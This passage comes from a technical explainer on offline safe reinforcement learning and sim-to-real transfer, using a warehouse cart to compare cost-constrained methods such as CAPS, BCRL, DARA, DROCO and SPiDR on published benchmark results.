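where $y$ is 1 for a desirable run and 0 for an undesirable one, $w_\tau$ is the run's weight, and $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ balance the two groups. This makes actions from desirable runs more probable and actions from undesirable runs less so. The sigmoid keeps training stable. Without it, the algorithm could improve its objective forever by making one bad action ever less probable.

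Under the same test design as in 2023, TraC stayed within the limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 31 for BC-Safe. Its average reward was also higher in all three groups of tasks, most clearly in MetaDrive, at 0.53 compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe.

### Do the unsafe runs help?

Gong and colleagues tested the value of each group by training TraC on three tasks with only desirable runs, only undesirable runs, or both. With only undesirable runs, the policies usually earned very little reward, and some incurred very high costs, because a policy that only avoids recorded mistakes still has many other actions to choose from. With only desirable runs, the policies earned high rewards at fairly low cost. Using both groups gave the best results.

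This suggests that unsafe runs are useful when added to good examples, but three tasks are a small sample. The undesirable group can also include safe runs with low rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unsafe ones. Since the reference policy normally imitates the whole dataset, even the version with only desirable runs had probably learned something from unsafe ones.

The effect of the reference policy was inconsistent across tasks. Replacing it with one that treats all actions as equally probable raised the average cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks from 0.52 to 0.99, but the whole increase came from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle.

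Unsafe runs can serve as positive examples. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from one set of runs chosen for low safety cost and another chosen for high reward. With its default settings, the policies kept safety cost within the limit on all six tasks in a sensitivity test.

Algorithms that estimate future cost depend more on unsafe data than imitation does. When Xue and colleagues trained such algorithms without unsafe data, the algorithms rarely produced safe policies. Haroon and Fleming obtained safe policies on most tasks by imitating only safe runs.

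### Changing the limit after training

TraC, CPQ, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE all need a separate model for each cost limit, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is inconvenient if the limits in the warehouse need to be stricter during the day, when more people are around. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes CAPS, which applies the limit only when the policy runs.

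In its basic form, CAPS trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, with most of their network in common. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS keeps a proposal if

$$c_{<t}+Q_C(s_t,a)\le\ell,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $Q_C$ assumes that the cautious policy takes over after this action. It then carries out the remaining proposal with the highest estimated reward, or the one with the lowest estimated cost if neither passes. With a limit of 20, suppose the cart has incurred a cost of 12 and the fast policy's next action has an estimated future cost of 6. The total is 18, so the cart may take it. Once the cost so far reaches 15, the same action would bring the total to 21, and CAPS rejects it.

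Chemingui and colleagues proved that, if some policy can meet the cost limit, the expected cost under CAPS exceeds that limit by at most $T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run. An action can lead by chance to different next states, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible difference between those states' lowest achievable future costs. Over 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would allow an excess of 50. The proof also assumes perfect cost estimates, which offline learning does not provide.

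CAPS stayed within the limit on 34 tasks, compared with 19 for CDT. Under strict limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, CAPS was safe on only 18 tasks and CDT on 11. Chemingui and colleagues also tried estimating the cost of each policy separately. The estimates were often above the limit, so this version kept choosing the most cautious action and earned much less reward.

### Using only recorded actions

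The best-performing version of CAPS uses implicit Q-learning to avoid evaluating untried actions during value learning. This method adds a second value, $V_C(s)$, for each state. Suppose the data contains two actions for similar states near a shelf, with future costs of 4 and 14. An ordinary average would give the state a value of 9, but implicit Q-learning can penalise overestimates more than underestimates. If overestimates count nine times as much, the value becomes 5, close to the cost of the better recorded action. The algorithm then uses $c+\gamma_c V_C(s')$ as its target, which requires no estimate for an action outside the data.

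Koirala and colleagues combine this technique with a restriction on the final policy. In their method, LSPC (latent safety-prioritised constraints), a generative model learns to turn a state and a short list of numbers $z$ into an action like those in the dataset. During training, each recorded action has the weight

$$\exp\bigl(\lambda\,(V_C(s)-Q_C(s,a))\bigr),$$

so actions with lower-than-usual future cost count for more. Here $\lambda$ only sets how strongly cost affects the weights. After training, values of $z$ near zero should produce typical, low-cost actions. Another network learns which $z$ gives the highest reward, but it may choose only values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Widening this range gives the policy more freedom and less protection. The range doesn't correspond to any particular cost limit, so an engineer still has to check what the policy costs.

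In their own tests, this policy's normalised costs averaged only 0.20 to 0.29 across the three groups of tasks, but a later re-run gave much worse results.

### The strongest results so far

*Beyond Hard Constraints* re-ran CAPS and LSPC alongside its own method, BCRL, which replaces CAPS's count of past costs with a budget that changes with the state. If the cart has a remaining budget $\delta$ and takes action $a$, the next budget is

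$$\delta'=V_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

In an example without discounting, the cart has a budget of 5 and takes an action with no immediate cost. It is then equally likely to reach a state where the lowest possible future cost is 1 or one where it is 7, so $Q_C$ is 4. If the budget stayed at 5, the cart would have no permitted action in the second state. BCRL's rule changes the budget to 2 in the first state and 8 in the second, which leaves one unit to spare in each and keeps the average at 5. The expected cost therefore stays within the limit if the estimates are exact, but a single run may exceed it.

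The next table covers all 38 DSRL tasks, with three limits and three seeds for each. The LSPC and CAPS scores come from the re-run.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward / cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |
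| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 34 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 | 20 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 38 |

BCRL is the only method here that met the limit on every task. Its reward is much higher than BC-Safe's in MetaDrive, but only slightly higher in the other two groups of tasks.

CAPS did about as well in the re-run as in its original paper, and exceeded the limit on the same four tasks. LSPC did much worse than in its original paper. On a driving task with dense traffic and a medium-difficulty road, for example, its normalised cost was 0.01 in the paper and 1.07 in the re-run. Different settings or random seeds might explain this, but an engineer should at least repeat the training before relying on LSPC's published costs.

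Stricter limits separate the methods more clearly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* tested 26 tasks, with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. Only its own method, FOCAL, and an earlier one, FISOR, met the limit on every task. Both pursue reward in states where they estimate violations are still avoidable, and try to reduce violations elsewhere. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both had an average normalised cost of 0.39, compared with 3.65 for CDT and 11.51 for CPQ. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on these tasks (0.47 against 0.33). It also took only 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18.

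Even these results don't mean that every trained policy was safe. On one navigation task, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one of the three policies must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit, and an engineer who trains only one policy could get a similarly unsafe one.

### Testing in the simulator that produced the data

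All these DSRL comparisons tested policies in the simulator that had produced the data. The scores therefore measure how well a method handles gaps in the data when the dynamics stay the same, and they don't show what would happen if braking distances changed.

The simulator also makes it easy to tune a method, because researchers can compare settings by running the resulting policies. TraC, for instance, treats the top 50% of safe runs as desirable in two of the simulators and the top 25% in the third. In a real warehouse, each comparison of such settings would mean letting a possibly unsafe policy drive the cart.

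The ship-navigation experiment in *Beyond Hard Constraints* is closer to real use because its data came from real vessels. BCRL reached the destination in 88% of test runs and had close encounters with other ships in 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains. LSPC had fewer close encounters, at 17%, but reached the destination in only 23% of runs. The tests were simulated, however, and the other ships only repeated their recorded paths, so they could not react to the policy.

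## Reusing simulated transitions when the real dynamics differ

If braking distances differ between the simulator and the warehouse, part of the simulated log is wrong, but discarding all of it would be wasteful. A company might have a million simulated transitions and only a few thousand from the real cart. Cross-domain offline reinforcement learning uses both kinds of data. Usually, a large source dataset and a small target dataset have the same states, actions and reward function but come from environments with different dynamics. Without interacting with either environment, the algorithm has to find a policy that earns a high reward in the target domain.

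### A safe stop that becomes a collision

Suppose the cart is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second and brakes as hard as it can from 1.5 metres away. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, so the cart stops in about 1.0 metre, half a metre before the wall. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.4, so the cart would need about 2.0 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 2 metres per second. The table treats the whole stop as one transition.

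| Field | Simulated record | Real cart |
|---|---|---|
| State | 1.5 m from wall, 4 m/s | 1.5 m from wall, 4 m/s |
| Action | brake fully | brake fully |
| Next state | 0.5 m from wall, stopped | at the wall, 2 m/s |
| Cost | 0 | 1 |

Both domains use the same cost rule, which assigns a cost of 1 to a collision. The recorded cost is wrong for the real cart because it is the cost of a next state that the real cart would not reach.

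### Why merging the datasets misleads

The simplest approach is to pool the two datasets and run an ordinary offline algorithm. Suppose the pooled data contains 200 simulated stops of this kind for every real one. The average cost of braking at 1.5 metres is then 1/201, or about 0.005, although the real cost is 1. Even a strict limit of 0.05 expected collisions per run would permit this stop. More simulated data would push the average closer to zero.

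The usual precaution in offline learning is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, but that doesn't help here because the pooled data contains this action many times. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show formally in *Beyond OOD State Actions* that a policy that stays within the data can be evaluated without error if the dynamics are deterministic and all the data comes from one domain, but that this guarantee doesn't hold for pooled data.

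In practice, merging sometimes helps anyway. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) tested it on walking and hopping robots in two simulated domains that differed in the robots' body mass. The table shows four of the results, scored so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. BCQ is the reward-only algorithm behind BCQ-Lag, and CQL is another offline algorithm, which gives low values to actions unlike those in the data.

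| Algorithm and target data | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus source data | Same, with DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, hopper, medium quality | 54.5 | 37.1 | 25.7 | 38.4 |
| CQL, hopper, log of early training | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| BCQ, walker, medium quality | 53.1 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| CQL, walker, medium and expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

Adding uncorrected source data lowered both hopper scores and raised both walker scores. DARA's correction gave better results than uncorrected data in all four cases, but in the second case the robot would still have done better without any source data.

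### Correcting the reward with two classifiers

DARA lowers the reward of source transitions that would be unlikely in the target domain. It uses the ratio of the recorded next state's probability under the target dynamics, $T(s'\mid s,a)$, to its probability under the source dynamics, $\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)$. Two classifiers can estimate this ratio without a model of either domain.

The first classifier looks at a full transition $(s,a,s')$ and estimates the probability that it came from the target dataset. By Bayes' rule,

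$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')\;p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)},$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ describes the pooled data. The same equation holds for $\tilde T$ with "source" in place of "target". Dividing one by the other cancels $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\Delta=\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)}=\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a)} .$$

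The second classifier, which takes only the state and action as input, supplies the last term. It is needed because a transition can look like source data for reasons unrelated to dynamics. For example, the source dataset is much larger, and its policies may have visited different states.

DARA then replaces each source reward $r$ with $r+\eta\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the modified data. Suppose the first classifier assigns a simulated stop a 0.1% chance of being real, and the second assigns its state and action a 1% chance. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, so the recorded next state is about ten times less likely on the real floor than in the simulator. $\Delta$ is then about −2.3, and with $\eta=1$ the reward falls by that amount.

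The correction also has a theoretical justification. For any policy,

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\Bigl[e^{\sum_t r_t/\eta}\Bigr]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde T}\Bigl[\sum_t\,(r_t+\eta\Delta_t)\Bigr],$$

where the left side averages over runs in the target domain and the right side over runs in the source domain. Raising the corrected reward in the source therefore raises a lower bound on a measure of success in the target. But this measure weights runs by the exponential of their reward, so a few very good runs can hide many bad ones. It's a poor basis for a safety claim.

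The idea comes from an online method called DARC, in which the agent keeps practising in the source domain. AIhub's *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (2020) introduces it as a way to learn mostly from experience that is easy to collect, with a limited amount from the target. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy trained with modified rewards alone behaves in the source domain similarly to an optimal target policy, but can behave differently under the target dynamics. They therefore add imitation learning.

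Liu, Zhang and Wang also tested DARA on a real four-legged robot, using policies trained on simulated data and a path that included stairs. With three source datasets, the correction increased the average distance the robot covered from 0.85 to 1.35, from 1.15 to 1.41 and from 1.27 to 1.55. The recordings from the real robot contained no rewards, because it couldn't measure its own position, but DARA's classifiers don't need rewards. A robot can cover more ground while also falling or colliding more often, so these distances don't show whether the corrected policies were safer.

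### Why correcting the reward leaves the cost wrong

Perfect classifiers would classify the simulated stop as impossible on the real floor. The exact value of $\Delta$ would then be minus infinity, but DARA limits it to between −10 and 10. With $\eta=1$, the record's reward falls by 10 and its cost stays at 0.

The lower reward may not be enough to discourage the manoeuvre. If driving fast and braking late originally earns 15 more units of reward than braking early, it still comes out ahead by 5 after the reduction. A constrained algorithm trained on this data would estimate the cost of the fast approach as 0, so the policy would appear to meet any cost limit even though it hits the wall every time. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier would fall towards zero because the estimated cost would not exceed the limit.

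The correction also measures how different the dynamics are, not how dangerous they are. If the real floor had more grip than the simulated one, some recorded collisions would be impossible because the cart would stop in time. DARA would lower the rewards of those records too, although their costs would be too high instead of too low.

The classifiers also need real examples to learn from. A careful company's target data would contain few or no emergency stops close to a wall. Both classifiers might then assign a 99.9% probability to the stop being simulated, the second one because its training data had no real record of that state and action. The two terms would cancel, $\Delta$ would be zero, and the record would keep its full reward. The classifiers could still learn something from real braking in open space, but the correction is least reliable in the dangerous states that a safe dataset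 leaves out.

### Choosing which transitions to keep

An algorithm can also discard source transitions that don't match the target dynamics, rather than change rewards. Two such filters, IGDF and OTDF, appear in most recent comparisons. IGDF scores transitions by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from mismatched ones. OTDF uses optimal transport, which measures how far the source data would have to move to coincide with the target data.

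Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, argue that a filter should also consider how good a transition is. Their test used a simulated hopping robot as the target. Half of the million source transitions came from random behaviour under the target's own dynamics, and half from an expert controlling a version with a larger head. Both filters kept 25% of the source data. IGDF kept only the random behaviour and its policy scored 39. The new method, DVDF, kept some of each and scored 67. It ranks transitions by

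$$\lambda\,h(s,a,s')+(1-\lambda)\,A(s,a),$$

where $h$ measures how well the dynamics match and $A$ is the advantage, estimated from the source data.

Their theory bounds the policy's shortfall in the target by a term for the policy's quality in the source, a term for the mismatch in dynamics, and a constant. The mismatch term has the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ that made the earlier bound on real cost so loose. The bound is a reason to consider both quality and dynamics, but it gives little guidance on how much mismatch is acceptable.

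For a cart with a cost limit, ranking by value could make the problem worse. The late stop is valuable in the simulator because the simulated cart brakes so well, so it would have a high advantage and might pass the filter even though it doesn't match the real dynamics.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a single advantage function trained on data pooled from several simulators can misrate runs from a particular one. For example, the best possible driving on a slippery simulated floor may look mediocre next to ordinary driving on a floor with good grip. Their method, V2A, infers which dynamics produced each run and rates the run against what was achievable under those dynamics. In a simulated running task, V2A scored 63 and DVDF scored 46. Engineers who store the friction and masses with each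 run would not need to infer them.

Even a transition that closely matches the target can mislead. Suppose the cart brakes hard for a tenth of a second, starting 1.14 metres from the wall at 3.2 metres per second. The simulated cart ends the step 0.86 metres from the wall at 2.4 metres per second, and the real cart ends it 0.84 metres away at 2.8. These two states are close together and both have a cost of 0. But the real cart could stop in about 0.75 metres from the simulated state, whereas from the real state it would need about 1.0 metre and would crash.

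Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in a jumping robot. With a light upper body, lifting a leg to 45 degrees leads to a long jump and a stable landing, but with a heavier one the same movement can end in a fall. They therefore compare what each transition implies about future reward. For a source transition, they compute

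$$\bigl|\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s'))\,\bigr| ,$$

where $V$ is a value function trained only on target data, and $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the reward and next state that a model predicts for the target. The larger this difference, the less the transition counts in training. The method uses reward only. The same formula with cost values would give the cart's step a difference of about 1, provided that the cost values and the model were accurate.

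Filtering and reweighting cannot correct the costs recorded in simulation. If every recorded stop from 1.5 metres has a cost of 0, any weighted average of those costs is also 0. A filter can remove the misleading records, but the algorithm then has to estimate the cost without any data on this stop.

### Rewriting the transition

Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, try to turn source transitions into valid target transitions. Their method, STC, keeps the two recorded states and changes the action. It trains an inverse model on target data to predict which action would lead from the first state to the second, then replaces the recorded action $a$ with the predicted action $\hat a$. It then adjusts the reward in proportion to the change in action, using a reward model also trained on target data.

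With so little target data, the inverse model often makes mistakes. When Yan and colleagues corrected every source transition, results improved in some environments and became much worse in others. STC therefore also trains a forward model, which predicts the next state from a state and action. It accepts a correction only if the forward model's prediction error is sufficiently smaller with $\hat a$ than with $a$. Otherwise it keeps the original record.

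This approach suits costs better than a reward penalty does. If the real cart carries twice the simulated load, it needs twice the braking force to slow down in the same way. A corrected record would keep the same two states but contain the larger force. The recorded cost of a collision would still be right, because a collision depends on where the cart ends up. A cost for excessive braking force, however, would need its own correction.

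On the slippery floor, though, no correct action exists, because the simulated cart decelerates at about 7.8 metres per second squared and the real one can't exceed 3.9 however hard it brakes. If the forward model is accurate, it will probably predict that no replacement action is much better than the original, so STC would keep the original record, including any cost of 0 stored in it.

### Further shifts after training

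The methods above deal with the difference between the source data and the target data, but the real system may change again after the target data has been collected, for example as tyres wear down or loads vary. To measure the effect of such changes, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, trained a policy with IGDF on large source and target datasets and then restricted the joints of the simulated target robot. The policy's score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and by 72.4% under a hard one. The losses were larger when the policy was trained with only a tenth of the target data.

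Their remedy, DROCO, changes how the algorithm values source transitions. Several models trained on the target data each predict a next state $\hat s'_i$. For a source transition, the algorithm moves its value estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\Bigl[V(s')-\beta\bigl(V(s')-\min_i V(\hat s'_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the recorded next state has a value of 10 and three models predict next states with values of 9, 7 and 4. With $\beta=1$, the bracket equals 4, the lowest of the three predicted values. With $\beta=0.5$, it equals 7. The ordinary update still applies to target transitions.

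In 16 simulated tasks without further changes, DROCO had the highest score on nine, and its scores totaled 1,105.2, compared with 969.8 for OTDF, the next best method. Qiao and colleagues also report how three methods trained on expert source data performed under new changes to a simulated running robot.

| Method | Score without change | Loss under a mild joint restriction | Loss under a mild change of body shape |
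|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | over 50% | 62.4% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | over 50% | 78.9% |

OTDF scored highest before the change and DROCO scored highest after it, with about 39 compared with OTDF's 30 when the body shape changed. So a ranking of methods in an unchanged target domain may not hold once the machine wears. DROCO's loss of 42% under a mild change is still large. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference between its two losses to its source data, which included a joint restriction but no change of body shape.

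The accompanying theorem assumes that the predicted next states include every next state possible in the target. The paper acknowledges that a handful of models trained on limited data can't ensure this. For costs, the corresponding update would use the highest predicted future cost instead of the lowest predicted reward. That might detect the late stop, but only if at least one model had learned that the real floor is slippery.

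### Transferring the direction of improvement

*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) learns how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones in the source data, then applies the same change to low-reward target transitions. It transfers this difference rather than the transitions themselves. For example, two transitions in a walking task may make similar progress with different effort, and the difference between them may still be informative when gravity changes.

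The method trains one network to compress transitions from both datasets into short vectors. Within each domain, it labels the 20% of transitions with the lowest rewards and the 20% with the highest. It then uses optimal transport to pair each low-reward source transition with a nearby high-reward one, and fits a linear function to the differences within pairs. To create a synthetic transition with a higher reward, it adds the function's output to a compressed low-reward target transition and decompresses the result. A standard offline algorithm trains on the synthetic and recorded data together.

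Won and colleagues tested the method with about a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. The table shows the average scores of this method and earlier ones over 24 combinations of simulated robot, dataset and change in gravity or body shape.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| BOSA (restricts learning to supported transitions) | 23 |
| IGDF | 28 |
| DARA | 28 |
| IQL on pooled data | 28 |
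| OTDF | 34 |
| STC | 44 |
| RIFT | 55 |

IQL (implicit Q-learning) is the reward-only form of the technique used in CAPS. DARA did no better than IQL on pooled data here or in the DROCO comparison (923.0 against 925.4 in total), so its gains in the 2022 paper don't seem to carry over reliably to other kinds of shift and smaller target datasets.

RIFT's lead over simple methods is smaller than the table suggests. On eight of the 24 combinations, Won and colleagues also ran their own version of IQL, choosing for each task whether to draw half or all of each training batch from the target data. On these eight, their version averaged 45, compared with 29 for the published IQL results and 46 for STC. RIFT, with the same choice available, averaged 56. It averaged 53 when the formula was learned from target data instead of source data, although the compression network had still been trained on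 both datasets. Much of the improvement therefore came from better use of the 5,000 target transitions.

The choice between the two mixtures also depended on scores in the target domain. These scores are easy to get when the target is another simulator, but getting them with a real cart would mean driving it with both policies.

With only 500 target transitions, RIFT did worse than the retuned IQL. Won and colleagues also state that the method can't guarantee that the learned change suits the target, or detect when it doesn't. For a cart with a cost limit, the learned change might turn a slow, safe approach to a wall into a fast one, because high-reward transitions in the cart's data are often the faster ones. The synthetic transition would have a predicted reward but no cost value.

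### Carrying the cost through the correction

DARA, DVDF, V2A, STC, DROCO and RIFT all optimise reward with no cost limit. *Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DASaR, which includes one. DASaR uses inverse dynamics to relabel both the reward and the cost of simulated experience, so that value estimates in the simulator match those for the real environment. The relabelled costs can still be too low, so DASaR also estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to make the cost estimates more cautious.

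Xue, Zhang and colleagues report that DASaR balances safety and reward well across a range of differences in dynamics. The second step is probably essential in cases like the slippery floor, where no real action reproduces the simulated stop, so relabelling alone has no correct action to assign. But the uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high where the model is wrong. If the model gets friction wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, the cost will stay too low.

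Other work on safety under changed dynamics adapts the policy or its model rather than the recorded data. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts with an agent that learned to be safe in a controlled environment and aims to keep it safe after the dynamics change. Earlier guarantees required the safety-related dynamics to stay the same. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2024) learns a policy and a dynamics model in simulation, fine-tunes the model on a small amount of real data, and adds a safety filter. During training in simulation, As and colleagues add uncertainty about the simulator to the cost.

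There is little evidence that correcting recorded data works on real machines. All the scores given here for DVDF, V2A, STC, DROCO and RIFT come from tests where the target is also a simulator, usually with one property changed, such as gravity or the range of a joint. A real warehouse differs from its simulator in many ways at once. DARA used a physical four-legged robot as a target, but its results measure distance and don't show whether a cost limit would have held.

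If the source simulator is still available, an engineer may be able to use it to replace the wrong costs. The engineer can set the simulator's friction to the floor's measured value of 0.4, restart from the recorded state and replay the braking commands. The new record includes the collision and its cost of 1. The replay has to run until the cart stops or hits the wall, because every step before the impact has a cost of 0 on either floor. Replaying works only for differences that the engineer has identified and the simulator can represent. If the friction could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the engineer can replay the commands at several values and store the highest cost.

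## Training across varied simulators so that the limit holds on first contact

Replaying recorded commands at several friction values shows how one manoeuvre would end on different floors. Domain randomisation uses the same kind of variation during training. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain property, such as friction from 0.4 to 0.8 and a load from 0 to 50 kilograms, and each simulated run draws its own values, so the policy has to cope with all of them. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, the engineer hopes the range is broad enough to include the real world. If it is, the engineer may be able to deploy the policy without training it on target data (zero-shot transfer).

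Robots trained this way have done well at difficult tasks. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the method from a real quadrotor that Sadeghi and Levine flew in 2017 with a policy trained in randomised simulations. A robot hand trained with the method later turned objects and then manipulated a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, the training software widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. But randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. The researchers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

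### How an average hides danger

To add a cost limit, the usual approach averages over the simulators. If $\xi$ stands for one simulator's friction, load and other properties, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\tilde J^{\,\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\tilde J_C^{\,\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\le\ell .$$

Suppose the limit on cost is 30 and the cart trains in two equally likely simulators. Its policy has a cost of 10 on the floor with good grip and 40 on the slippery one. The average is 25, so the policy passes, but if the real floor is like the slippery one, the real cost is 40. Training on the slippery floor more often helps only slowly, since the average is still 28, under the limit, when 60% of the runs use that floor.

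Besides averaging, a small error shared by every simulator can also make randomisation produce an unsafe policy. As and colleagues construct an example in which the agent chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one, then stays forever in either a rewarding but harmful state or a harmless one. Suppose every simulator gives the bold action a 55% chance of leading to the harmful state and the cautious action a 50% chance, while the true chances are 60% and 55%. If the limit allows at most a 55% chance of reaching the harmful state, training picks the bold action, which breaks the limit in reality. Preparing for the worst simulator would not help either, because all of them give the same chances.

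### Preparing for the worst simulator

When the simulators do disagree, a stricter rule is to require the policy to meet the limit in every one of them. This is a robust CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi}\tilde J^{\,\xi}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\xi}\tilde J_C^{\,\xi}(\pi)\le\ell .$$

It rejects the policy whose cost is 40 on the slippery floor. If the real system matches one of the simulators in the set, or is no worse than the worst of them, the real cost also stays within the limit.

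The worst case is hard to compute because the algorithm has to find the worst simulator for its current policy, and that simulator can change whenever the policy does. The worst simulator for cost may also differ from the worst for reward. For example, a slippery floor might cause the most collisions, while a heavy load might reduce deliveries the most. According to As and colleagues, these methods also typically require engineers to change their training software significantly. The resulting policy can also be very conservative, because one implausible simulator is enough to rule out fast driving.

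*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a method that considers a distribution of possible dynamics and gives more weight to those that lead to higher cost or lower reward, rather than searching for a single worst model. Suppose four equally likely models predict future costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 after an action. The average is 25 and the worst case is 40, while a risk measure that averages the worst half gives 35. Queeney and Benosman prove that optimising such a measure is equivalent to preparing for the worst distribution of models in a certain set, which is less strict than preparing for the worst model.

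*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU, which has the softer requirement, with a method that trains against worst-case models. RAMU was less safe, staying within the limit in 80% of test environments compared with 87% for the worst-case method, but it earned slightly more reward.

### Adding the simulators' disagreement to the cost

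SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps ordinary domain randomisation and changes only the cost. The name is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\tilde J_C^{\,\xi}(\pi)\bigr]+\frac{\gamma_c L_C}{1-\gamma_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\bigl[D_\xi(s,a)\bigr].$$

The first term is the average simulated cost. In the second, $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that simulator $\xi$ predicts and the real ones. It measures how far the predictions would have to move to match reality. If the predicted and real next states are both deterministic, it is the distance between them. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in that simulator. $L_C$ is the most that expected future cost can change when the state moves by one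 unit.

Suppose moving the cart one metre changes its expected future cost by at most 10, and $\gamma_c=0.99$. An average error of 5 millimetres per step then adds at most 4.95 to the cost, so a policy with a cost of 25 in simulation would stay below 30 in reality. The earlier bound would be useless here because it measured overlap instead of distance.

The assumption about $L_C$ can fail, though. If a cart moves deterministically and either barely stops short of the shelf or barely hits it, a difference of one millimetre can change its future cost from 0 to 1, so no finite $L_C$ of reasonable size exists. The assumption is more plausible when noise makes the outcome uncertain or when light contact adds little cost.

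The bound suggests a remedy, which is to add the second term to the cost during training:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma_c L_C}{1-\gamma_c}\,\max_{\xi}D_\xi(s,a).$$

If a policy keeps its expected total of $\tilde c$ within the limit in simulation, its real cost is within the limit too. But nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with $\kappa\,v(s,a)$, where $\kappa$ is a weight that the engineer chooses and $v$ measures how much several simulators disagree about the next state:

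$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\bigr).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$th number in the next state predicted by simulator $i$, such as the cart's speed. The table shows one 0.1-second step for a cart moving at 4 metres per second in three simulators, each with a different friction coefficient.

| Action | Next speed, friction 0.4 (m/s) | Friction 0.6 | Friction 0.8 | $v$ |
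|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Brake fully | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 0.026 |

With $\kappa=20$, each step of full braking adds about 0.5 to the cost. Gentle braking adds nothing, because all three floors have enough grip for it. Coasting adds nothing at first, but a cart that coasts too long has to brake fully later. The policy can therefore avoid the penalty by braking early and gently, which is also the safe way to drive on an unknown floor.

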